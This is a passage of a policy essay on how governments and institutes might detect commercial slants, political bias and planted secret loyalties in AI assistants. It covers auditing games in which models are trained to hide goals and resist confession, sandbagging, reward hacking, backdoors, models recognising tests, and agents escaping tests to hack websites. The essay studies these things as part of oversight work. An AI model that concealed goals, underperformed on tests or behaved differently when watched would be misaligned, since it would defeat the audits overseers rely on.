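If the same five-point tilt appears in only 1 per cent of prompts, perhaps when a buyer mentions poor eyesight, the average shift is 0.05 points. Since n is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, a shift a hundred times smaller needs about ten thousand times as many prompts, or 15.7 million for each brand. At one cent a prompt, testing for the tilt costs about $31 if it appears in every prompt and about $314,000 if it appears in 1 per cent of them. A government could afford that, but it would struggle to write millions of properly different prompts, and the company might well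 notice them.

A tester needs fewer prompts if they are divided into topics. Suppose there are a hundred topics of equal size and the slant covers exactly one of them. Testing them all gives a hundred chances of a false alarm, so the tester needs a stricter threshold, which raises the requirement to about 3,720 prompts per brand for each topic. The total is roughly 740,000 prompts, instead of 31 million. A tester who is tipped off about which topic to examine again needs only 1,560 per brand.

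Broad slants are therefore easy to find, and they also cause most of the commercial harm. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026). If one in a hundred of them asked about phones in a given week, a broad five-point tilt would change about 600,000 recommendations, and the narrow version about 6,000. A company that wants to sell more phones would gain little from a slant too rare to measure. This is less true of very expensive purchases, and much less true of a secret loyalty, which might do its damage in one important conversation.

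### Regulators who already have the power

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive advertising. Wu and colleagues point out that this covers rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it sold positions in rankings it had called objective. A chatbot that secretly took money for recommendations would be doing much the same.

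OpenAI's promise also helps the FTC, because a company that breaks a clear promise to consumers may be deceiving them. The law is less clear about an assistant that favours its maker's phones. Nobody has paid for the recommendation, and buyers might expect a company to promote its own products. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had advertised the assistant as impartial.

Competition law deals more directly with a company that favours itself, but mainly when the company is powerful. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping service above its rivals' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The EU's Digital Markets Act now forbids companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers from favouring themselves in rankings. Neither rule would be likely to cover a small phone maker whose assistant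 did the same.

These laws are still largely untested on chatbot recommendations, and the FTC's current investigation may not settle how they apply. The agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, it will examine whether they engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm to consumers from rogue AI systems. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* links the investigation to agents that escaped their tests and carried out cyber-attacks. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts it with an earlier inquiry into competition and cloud partnerships. None of the three articles mentions advertising or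 product favouritism, but the FTC could still look at them because the law it is using also covers these practices.

The case for leaving commercial slants to these regulators is strong. They routinely compare sales claims with the facts, and they can do so without defining political neutrality. They also don't depend on a developer's goodwill. The FTC plans to send the companies formal demands for information and to seek testimony from their top executives. In a case about favouritism, the same powers could uncover a system prompt or an email with instructions to slant the model's answers, which would be stronger evidence than the results of millions of test prompts. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for the harm their products do, so a company that told its model to promote a sponsor would struggle to avoid liability by blaming the model.

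Their main weakness is that they rarely see a model before the public does. Few users would notice a slant or complain, so it could influence purchases for months before anybody opened a case. This matters less for commercial favouritism than for a dangerous weapons capability, because a court can order refunds for overpriced phones, and because an early test would miss any sponsor's instructions that a company added after release. Early testing would mainly help with preferences that a model picks up in training, such as those Parikh found.

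The Indian Express reports that the FTC under Ferguson has aligned itself with President Trump's priorities, so it might also be slower to pursue a company that the White House likes.

The best arrangement is probably for an institute to measure commercial slants and a market regulator to decide whether they break the law. Developers might then hesitate to share unreleased models with the institute, because its findings could lead to a fine. The institute could largely avoid this by testing for commercial slants only in products already on sale, which it can buy like any other customer.

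## Audits of models with a planted hidden goal

A tester who asks enough shopping questions will notice that an assistant favours a sponsor. A model that serves its maker's chief executive may be harder to catch, because whoever made it loyal may also have trained it to hide the loyalty. Auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden goal and other people try to work out what it is, provide the most useful evidence on whether an institute would find such a model if its government told it to look.

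### Auditing games with human teams

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes one such game. Samuel Marks and his colleagues trained a model to conceal its goal of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

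That is a good success rate, but a loyalty to an executive would probably be harder to find. Chasing high scores could affect a model's behavior in almost any conversation, while loyalty needs to affect it only when the executive's interests are at stake. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites the same experiment and says that asking models directly about their goals has had mixed success when auditors have a realistic level of access.

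In another game from 2025, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging). Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

Games like these take people a lot of time, and a team can't replay one once it knows the answer. An institute would need a faster method to check every update of every major assistant.

### Automated auditors

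Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, had an AI agent do the auditing. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models subtly promoted themselves, and others leaned towards Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

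The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. This tool wrote up to 100 varied openings and had the model continue each one as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The success rate was 53.2 per cent with a tool that made the model write the user's messages, and 51.6 per cent with one that supplied the first words of the model's reply.

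Tools for looking inside the model helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, they slightly lowered it. On the hardest group, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An institute looking for a deliberate loyalty should probably expect results closer to those on the harder models, since anybody who plants one will want it to stay hidden. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which of their models most resemble the ones auditors will face.

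The success rate also depended heavily on the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback | Rarely | 15 of 16 |

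The extra tool in the top two rows is Petri, an open-source program that holds its own test conversations and summarises them for the investigator. The bottom two rows show the best results from models with the weaker training against confession.

The model that praised Anthropic's researchers most resembles the journalist's assistant, because it treated people differently depending on their employer. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and examining the model's internals didn't help. The tool that worked made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated people from other AI companies. A model loyal to its maker's chief executive might bring up his name in the same way.

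Petri made the investigator worse at finding the animal-welfare behaviour because the investigator relied too much on Petri's summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. An institute that bought a ready-made auditor designed for catastrophic risks could rely on it too much in the same way.

### Right guesses and false accusations

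These success rates overstate the investigator's ability, because each run allowed ten guesses and the investigator knew there was something to find. When it could only chat with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it made 160 guesses over 16 runs, and only one run's list contained the right answer. An institute that didn't already know the answer could not have told which list was right.

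It would also have to worry about innocent models. Suppose one model in a hundred has a secret loyalty, and an audit catches 58 per cent of those but wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the rest. The chance that an accused model really is loyal is then

(0.01 × 0.58) / (0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.10

or about one in ten. The 5 per cent is only a guess, since every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill could not survive nine false accusations for every correct one. It would have to treat an audit's result as a reason to investigate further, not as a finding to publish.

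A model's confession would not prove that it had a hidden goal either. One tool in AuditBench altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

Passing a standard test is equally weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish developers' released models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They add that models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response.

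### A short list of suspects

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have an advantage here. Under the paper's definition, a model can be secretly loyal without lying. It could qualify by writing just one thin sentence about the chief executive's lawsuits, if somebody at the company had arranged for it to do so.

The advantage is that a planted loyalty serves a particular person or group. A model whose training goes wrong by accident could end up with almost any goal, but relatively few people have both the means and the motive to make a leading model serve them. Dave Banerjee, one of the paper's authors, estimates in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that there are about 25 high-priority suspects. They are senior officials in adversary states, senior officials in the US and allied governments, and the leaders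 of AI companies. Adding every employee with access to the training systems would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000.

An institute could work through such a list, comparing the model's answers about each suspect with its answers about similar people. Suppose a model leaves out an important criticism in 60 per cent of its answers about its maker's boss and in 50 per cent of those about other executives. The institute would need about 760 answers on each suspect and another 760 on similar people, by the sample-size formula used for phone brands with a stricter threshold to allow for 25 comparisons. That comes to 38,000 answers for all 25 suspects, or $380 at one cent each. Checking 2,000 people would take about five million answers and cost $50,000, which a government could afford.

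The calculation works only if the favouritism shows up in ordinary questions about the boss. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that some planted loyalties escaped most black-box audits even when the auditors knew whom the model was loyal to. Knowing this helped, but checking the training data worked better. The list of suspects is therefore still useful, but less so when the loyalty appears only in rare circumstances.

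Another advantage, Banerjee suggests, is that one person is unlikely to have corrupted the models of several competing companies, so a government could give all the models the same work and investigate where one model's output differed from the others'. This wouldn't work if one company moved far ahead of its competitors, which he thinks is more likely than not.

According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the position paper advises governments to invest in evaluation methods now, buy AI from several vendors, and get their evaluation tools from a source other than the company being evaluated. The last of these is difficult. AuditBench used Claude models to investigate and to judge, so an institute that wanted to use it to audit Claude would have to rebuild it with another company's models, and then check those models too.

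The paper also recommends that developers include tests for particular principals in their own safety audits and limit even executives' access to their training systems. Both are sensible, but we can hardly rely on a company to investigate its own chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. They consider hostile states the most likely attackers and insiders only moderately likely, but say executives need particular scrutiny.

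### Is political bias really the easiest to find?

*AI Integrity* is a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. It divides subverted models into three types:

- Systematic ideological bias, such as consistent support for the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying type, because a tester can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects.
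- Basic backdoors, where a trigger phrase or a clue in the context sets off harmful behaviour. These are harder to find, because they can stay dormant during a test.
- Sophisticated secret loyalties, where the model schemes for its principal in many different situations and needs no trigger. They call this the most severe long-term threat because scheming is so hard to detect.

The American institute's evaluation of DeepSeek found a clear political slant in Chinese with only 190 questions, which supports ranking such slants among the easier ones to catch. The self-promoting models in AuditBench were also easy to catch through ordinary chat. This suggests that broad commercial favouritism has a similar place in the ranking.

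However, scepticism about AI regulation is also a political bias, and chat alone revealed it in only one of 16 runs because it appeared only when somebody discussed specific laws. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated many of the party's talking points in Chinese but very few in Spanish. How often a slant appears seems to matter more than whether it is political. Banerjee and Aarne's ranking partly reflects their definitions, since they count a bias as systematic only if it appears consistently.

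A model's deference to an executive can also be easy to find. Users noticed within two days that Grok 4 was consulting its owner's opinions, but nobody had trained it to hide this. Loyalty to a chief executive could therefore fall anywhere in the ranking, depending on how carefully someone had concealed it.

The claim that models scheming for a principal would be the hardest to catch is a prediction, because Banerjee and Aarne think that models able to do this do not exist yet. The Russia-leaning models in AuditBench had only a subtle preference in policy discussions, which is closer to an ideological bias than to scheming. The prediction is still reasonable, because a model that could choose when to help its boss would have good reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

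Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to hire staff to test for ideological bias, but they admit that such assessments easily become political and always involve some subjective judgment about what is neutral. A political slant may therefore be harder for an institute to judge than a secret loyalty to the maker's boss, even though it may be easier to find.

### What access an auditor needs

Banerjee and Aarne call black-box testing inadequate, and say that examining a model's internals can often reveal backdoors that such testing misses. In AuditBench, though, the best tools were black-box ones. The two claims are compatible because an investigator in AuditBench could usually bring out a behaviour by raising the right subject, while somebody who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester would type.

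AuditBench's "black-box" tools need more access than a customer gets through an ordinary chat window. The auditor must be able to make the model continue raw text, write the user's messages or begin its reply with particular words. A developer could allow this without handing over the model. That would probably be the easiest way to improve an institute's chances, though this access made little difference with the best-concealed behaviours.

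For those, the auditor may need to see the training data, though *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that innocent-looking data can pass on a hidden trait. Records of who changed the model and who approved its release might reveal more. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects anyone planting a loyalty to have an automated AI researcher do the work. The attacker would have to explain in fairly plain language what they wanted, so he recommends monitoring what people ask these systems to do.

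The institutes have described rather different access. The reduced safeguards that NIST mentions do little to show whose interests a model serves. The American institute can download many Chinese models, but in its GLM-5.2 assessment it used American ones through cloud services. It is therefore better placed to examine a Chinese model for loyalty to Beijing than an American one for loyalty to its maker's chief executive.

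The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony, so it would be better equipped than either institute to find out who had ordered a loyalty to be planted in a model. But it would first need a reason to investigate, and an institute's audit could provide one.

An institute may also be less capable than the company it audits. In AuditBench, a recent model investigated an older and weaker one, but an institute would often have to use older tools to audit a newer, unreleased model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that secret loyalties could be very difficult to detect if a developer has a large technological lead over the bodies that oversee it.

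### Are today's models too weak to serve a boss?

A sceptic could call this work premature. Banerjee and Aarne themselves write that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf. If they are right, an institute that spent its budget on strategic loyalties would be looking for something that doesn't exist while real models helped criminals hack into banks.

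This objection doesn't apply to the journalist's assistant. To play down one man's lawsuits, the assistant needs only a habit, not a strategy, and a company could create that habit through training or a line of instructions. The sceptic's objection is stronger for a model that looks for its own opportunities to help its principal.

Banerjee replies that such a model would become dangerous once AI systems could do AI research on their own, because it could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* sets the threshold at a similar point, when AI reaches the level of human experts in this research. Banerjee mentions superhuman persuasion as another possible threshold, since a model might talk its overseers out of their suspicions, but he calls this speculative. The British institute's finding that AI systems can out-argue champion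 debaters makes this threshold slightly less speculative.

The research threshold may not be far off. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. They say leading companies expect AI agents to be developing their successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. These are the companies' own figures and forecasts, and people still decide the overall direction of research and whether to release a model. But Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that its staff review about 0.0001 per cent of its agents' activity, or less. Staff could easily miss a loyalty that passed from one model to the next.

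The claim that models lack agency also looks weaker now. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. These attempts are evidence that models can act on their own initiative. They don't show loyalty to anybody, but a model would need the same skills to serve a principal.

If current models are too weak to scheme well, this is a good time to practise catching them. Banerjee compares a model whose written reasoning is constantly observed to a sleeper agent permanently attached to a brain scanner, and he expects the advantage this gives observers to shrink as models become more capable. An institute could start by running its own auditing games, in which one team gives some models a loyalty to a fictional chief executive and leaves others unchanged, and a second team tries to identify the loyal ones. The institute would learn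 how many loyal models it missed and how often it would have wrongly accused a company.

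## The US federal rules on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order about slant in the AI models that the federal government buys, two months before the American institute published its test of DeepSeek for Chinese party narratives. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires agency heads to buy only large language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

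The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

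Because of that last clause, the order mainly restricts covert slants. A model can give a socialist's case for rent control if the user asks for one, because the user has prompted the slant. A company can also sell a conservative assistant, as long as users can easily find out about its slant. The order does not define "readily accessible", so it is unclear whether a company could comply by publishing its instructions on a web page that few people read.

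Of the three invented assistants, the order applies best to the one that quietly argues against rent control, but only if someone at the company intended the slant. Favoring the maker's phones or protecting its chief executive is hardly ideological. An agency could still object to both under the truth-seeking principle, which requires objectivity, but Trump's examples suggest he had other faults in mind. They include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a chatbot that said a user should not misgender anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

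### What vendors have to document

On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* points out that the memo uses "woke" only in the order's title, and compares the memo to ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts.

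Agencies had to put the principles into every new contract for a language model, and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The policies must give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. The memo expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

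Every vendor has to supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to send feedback about answers that break the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

A vendor could supply all four without ever testing its model for political slant. Agencies may ask for more if they see a need, especially for a chatbot that serves the public. The optional list includes the system prompt, the content filters, any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. It also covers changes by a reseller that did not build the model.

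The system prompt would be the most useful of these for catching a covert slant, because it would show a written instruction to play down the chief executive's lawsuits, though not a habit the model learned in training. Vought also tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable, so they usually have to rely on the vendor's description of the model.

If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor must then pay for the model's removal. However, the direct financial stakes are small. *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (Federal News Network, 2025) reports that 43 agencies had signed up to cheap AI contracts arranged by the General Services Administration (GSA), with some licences sold for a dollar or less. A company would probably worry more about the publicity and about losing federal customers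 before it could charge them a normal price.

### The principles meet the contract lawyers

GSA spent much of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a contract clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), came out in March and went further than the White House had. It would have required vendors, on request, to document their models' known biases, "including commercial, political, or personal considerations". That wording covers a slant towards a product, a political view or the maker's boss, as long as the vendor knows about the slant and admits it.

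The draft would also have given the government the right to test the version of a model its staff used, at any time and with its own benchmarks. Officials would not have had to disclose the questions. The law firm Baker Botts objected in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the draft set no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. The firm warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological, even though state laws increasingly require such tests.

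GSA softened the clause in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA dropped a reference to DEI and promised vendors written notice and a chance to correct a breach before it ended a contract over the principles. BSA, the software companies' trade association, still called the principles infeasible to implement and said that a contractor building on another company's model cannot impose requirements on the model's developer.

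The version that GSA issued on 28 September 2026 drops most of the language on neutrality. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change. She said it showed how unworkable the earlier requirement was "both technically and contractually", according to FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

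Some of the remaining rules could still help expose a slant. The government keeps its right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must report a change that materially increases bias within seven days. This matters because most of Grok's political episodes began with a change to its instructions. MeriTalk's article *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that when a model reasons or searches before it answers, it must provide a summary of the steps it records, even to developers who use it through an API. xAI's API hid Grok 4's reasoning in 2025. Under the new clause, an agency that bought such a model might at least have seen it searching for Elon Musk's posts.

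The same clause caps what a contractor pays for removing its model at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. xAI sold Grok to the government for 42 cents per agency, so if GSA applied the new clause to an order at that price, xAI would owe at most about ten cents.

The Pentagon has kept the original principles. Three weeks after GSA issued its clause, John Tenaglia, the defence department's head of contracting policy, sent buyers templates to help them "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relays Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Tenaglia told the buyers that compliance was mandatory. A company that sells one model to both customers may therefore have to promise the Pentagon neutrality and GSA only reasonable efforts at accuracy.

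### What the institute has to do with it

The American institute has no public role in enforcing these rules. Vought does not name it in his memo, and he excludes from the memo's scope the development of general methods for testing AI, which is the institute's main work. He neither asks the institute to develop a test for slant nor forbids it from doing so.

The institute does help the government buy AI. On 18 March 2026, a week after the agencies' deadline, it announced an agreement with GSA to support USAi, a platform on which federal staff can try out models from several companies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) gives the aim as evaluating "performance, security, and functionality" in real work. GSA's announcement adds that the institute will supply tools and help choose benchmarks, and that the two bodies will write checklists for other agencies.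 Neither announcement mentions bias or neutrality.

GSA has nevertheless reserved the right to test models for ideological content, and it has an agreement with the government's best-known AI testers. It would be natural for GSA to ask them to write the test questions. Staff who had just built a test for Chinese Communist Party talking points could do so, but they would be judging their own superiors.

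The administration has already tried to steer the institute's partners. In early March 2025, NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium, a network of companies, universities and other organisations (Biometric Update, *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*). In it, NIST told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), which credits Wired with the story. NIST also removed "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) said this raised questions about an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

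Political pressure also came from outside the government. In the same month, the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, requested the institute's documents from the Biden years containing terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". Any test of political slant the institute publishes now could attract a similar request after the next change of president.

NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and gave it six task groups. One is the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations Group (MeriTalk, 2026). The name suggests that someone at NIST still regards bias as a technical subject, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements. There is no sign yet that the group has tested an American model for political slant.

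### The complaint about Grok

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, makes the fullest case that the rules are too weak. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies can leave existing contracts unchanged for a long time. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so it could supply Grok until about March 2027 without accepting the new terms. The memo is due to expire nine months later.

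She also complains that users' reports of biased answers usually go to the vendor, which then decides what to do about them. This is a fair objection to the feedback inbox, but agencies must also set up their own reporting process, and a diligent agency could count its staff's reports.

Hickok's group and other civil society organisations told the budget office that buying Grok breached Trump's order. They cited Grok's claims about "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. The Pentagon offers the model on GenAI.mil, a platform open to more than three million military and civilian staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign of any.

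The complaint is strong on truth-seeking, because casting doubt on the number of people murdered in the Holocaust is a plain failure of historical accuracy. On neutrality, xAI would have several defences. It blamed the South African claims on an unauthorised change to the prompt, so it could argue that it did not intend them. It could also argue that letting users see its prompts satisfied the order, since a user who could read an instruction to ignore criticism of Musk arguably had ready access to the judgment behind it. The version the government bought may also have had different instructions from the one on X.

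An independent test of the government's version would settle that last point, but nobody has published one. According to a government statement that Hickok quotes, GSA's platform had no safeguards beyond those of the model providers.

Critics fear selective enforcement more than weak enforcement. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and its coalition partners said that GSA had substantially improved its clause by June, but they called the remaining provision on "unbiased AI principles" technically infeasible, poorly defined and vulnerable to political misuse. Even without a clear definition of neutrality, officials could punish a company for lacking it. Musk's model, Grok, stayed in use despite a detailed complaint, which gives this worry some support, but a single case cannot show whether the government would have treated another company's model more strictly.

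### The administration's case

Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying when he signed the order that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. In the order itself, he argues more carefully that the government should be hesitant to regulate private models but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. He also told the budget office to allow for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive and let vendors comply through disclosure.

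This is a reasonable position for a customer. A civil servant who asks a chatbot to summarise the research on rent control needs a complete answer, as does a citizen who asks a government chatbot about benefits. The administration is also responding to a real problem, since all five of the newer models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested leaned liberal.

The order's weak point is that it singles out DEI. Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the administration treats a properly designed model as a source of neutral truth, and attempts to reduce discrimination as interference. She cites an algorithm used in American hospitals that assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients. Correcting the algorithm would make it more accurate, but an official who regarded all work on racial bias as DEI might see the correction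 as a breach of the order. An order that named no ideology, or several from both left and right, would have been easier to defend.

### How the developers measure it

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political slant in the months after the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from a charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. Another model scores each answer for five faults: giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage without good reason.

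OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed more bias on emotionally charged ones. When OpenAI applied the same scoring to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, it estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of answers showed any sign of political bias.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks because most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in a thousand were political and a tenth of those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.01 per cent. A voter asking about rent control needs to know the rate among political answers.

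Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One request might ask for an essay on why the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better, and the other for an essay on why the Republicans' is. A Claude model compares the two answers in each pair and judges whether they are equally thorough, engaged and well argued. It also records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges the other side. Anthropic released the questions so that others could repeat the test.

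| Model | Pairs handled even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences at the top may mean nothing. Treat each pair as a pass or a fail. If all 1,350 pairs were independent, the standard error of the gap between 97 and 94 per cent would be

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,350 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 1,350) ≈ 0.008

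or 0.8 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points would be convincing. But nine pairs on abortion are not nine separate pieces of evidence. If all the pairs on a topic went the same way, there would really be only 150 observations. The standard error would then rise to about 2.4 points, and chance could easily explain the gap. The truth lies somewhere in between. Llama 4's score is clearly lower on either assumption.

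Grok 4 scored 96 per cent on Anthropic's test, although four months earlier it had looked up its owner's opinions before saying whom it supported in a war. xAI had changed the model's instructions since then, but the test would probably have missed the behaviour anyway, because its prompts mostly specify which side the model should take. OpenAI's questions are closer to ordinary use, but OpenAI used them only on its own models.

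In both cases a developer wrote the questions, chose the grader and published a flattering result. Vought's memo allows this kind of evidence, and gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. Without any new science, an institute could run both sets of questions on every major model, as government staff and ordinary customers use it, and add secret questions of its own.

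### Can a model be neutral at all?

Every such test contains a definition of neutrality, and the definitions conflict. Anthropic's paired prompts give a model a higher score for treating both sides alike. If most good studies found that rent control reduces the supply of housing, a model that wrote equally confident essays for and against it would be neutral by Anthropic's definition but would mislead a voter about the evidence. A model that added more caveats to the less supported essay would be more accurate but would get a lower score. Trump's order requires both truth-seeking and neutrality, but gives vendors no guidance for cases where the two conflict.

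Hickok doubts that a model can meet even the truth-seeking principle, because it reproduces patterns in its training data and has no mechanism for establishing facts. But a buyer can check the model's answers against good sources even if the model has no such mechanism.

Neutrality is harder to check. Jillian Fisher, who led the experiment in which slanted models changed people's budgets, and other researchers argued in a 2025 paper that political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. Someone has to choose the training data, the wording and which facts come first, and each choice helps one side a little. Refusing to answer also helps whichever side benefits from silence. Fisher and her co-authors borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so one model can be more neutral than another.

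They describe ways to get closer to neutrality. A model can decline to answer, set out several reasonable views, or tell the user that its answer has a slant. A developer can apply the same rules to every topic and disclose how it built the system. A society can also make sure that people can choose among models with different leans, as they can with newspapers.

The techniques have drawbacks. A model that refused every question about rent control would be useless to a voter who asked one. If a model sets out several views, somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable, and most people would want to leave out Holocaust denial, for example. Labels may not help much, since shoppers in Salvi's experiment chose sponsored books almost as often when the chatbot labelled them.

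A government tester should publish several measurements, such as how symmetrically a model argues, how accurate it is on settled facts, how often it refuses each side and how its answers compare with those of voters. Readers who care most about accuracy could then reach a different conclusion from readers who care most about balance. The tester could also ask people from both parties to propose the topics.

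### What free-speech law allows

The First Amendment restricts the American government far less as a buyer than as a regulator. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family-planning advice that excluded abortion counselling, because it could choose what to pay for. An agency can likewise insist on an even-handed chatbot for its own staff, and probably on one that defends the agency's policies.

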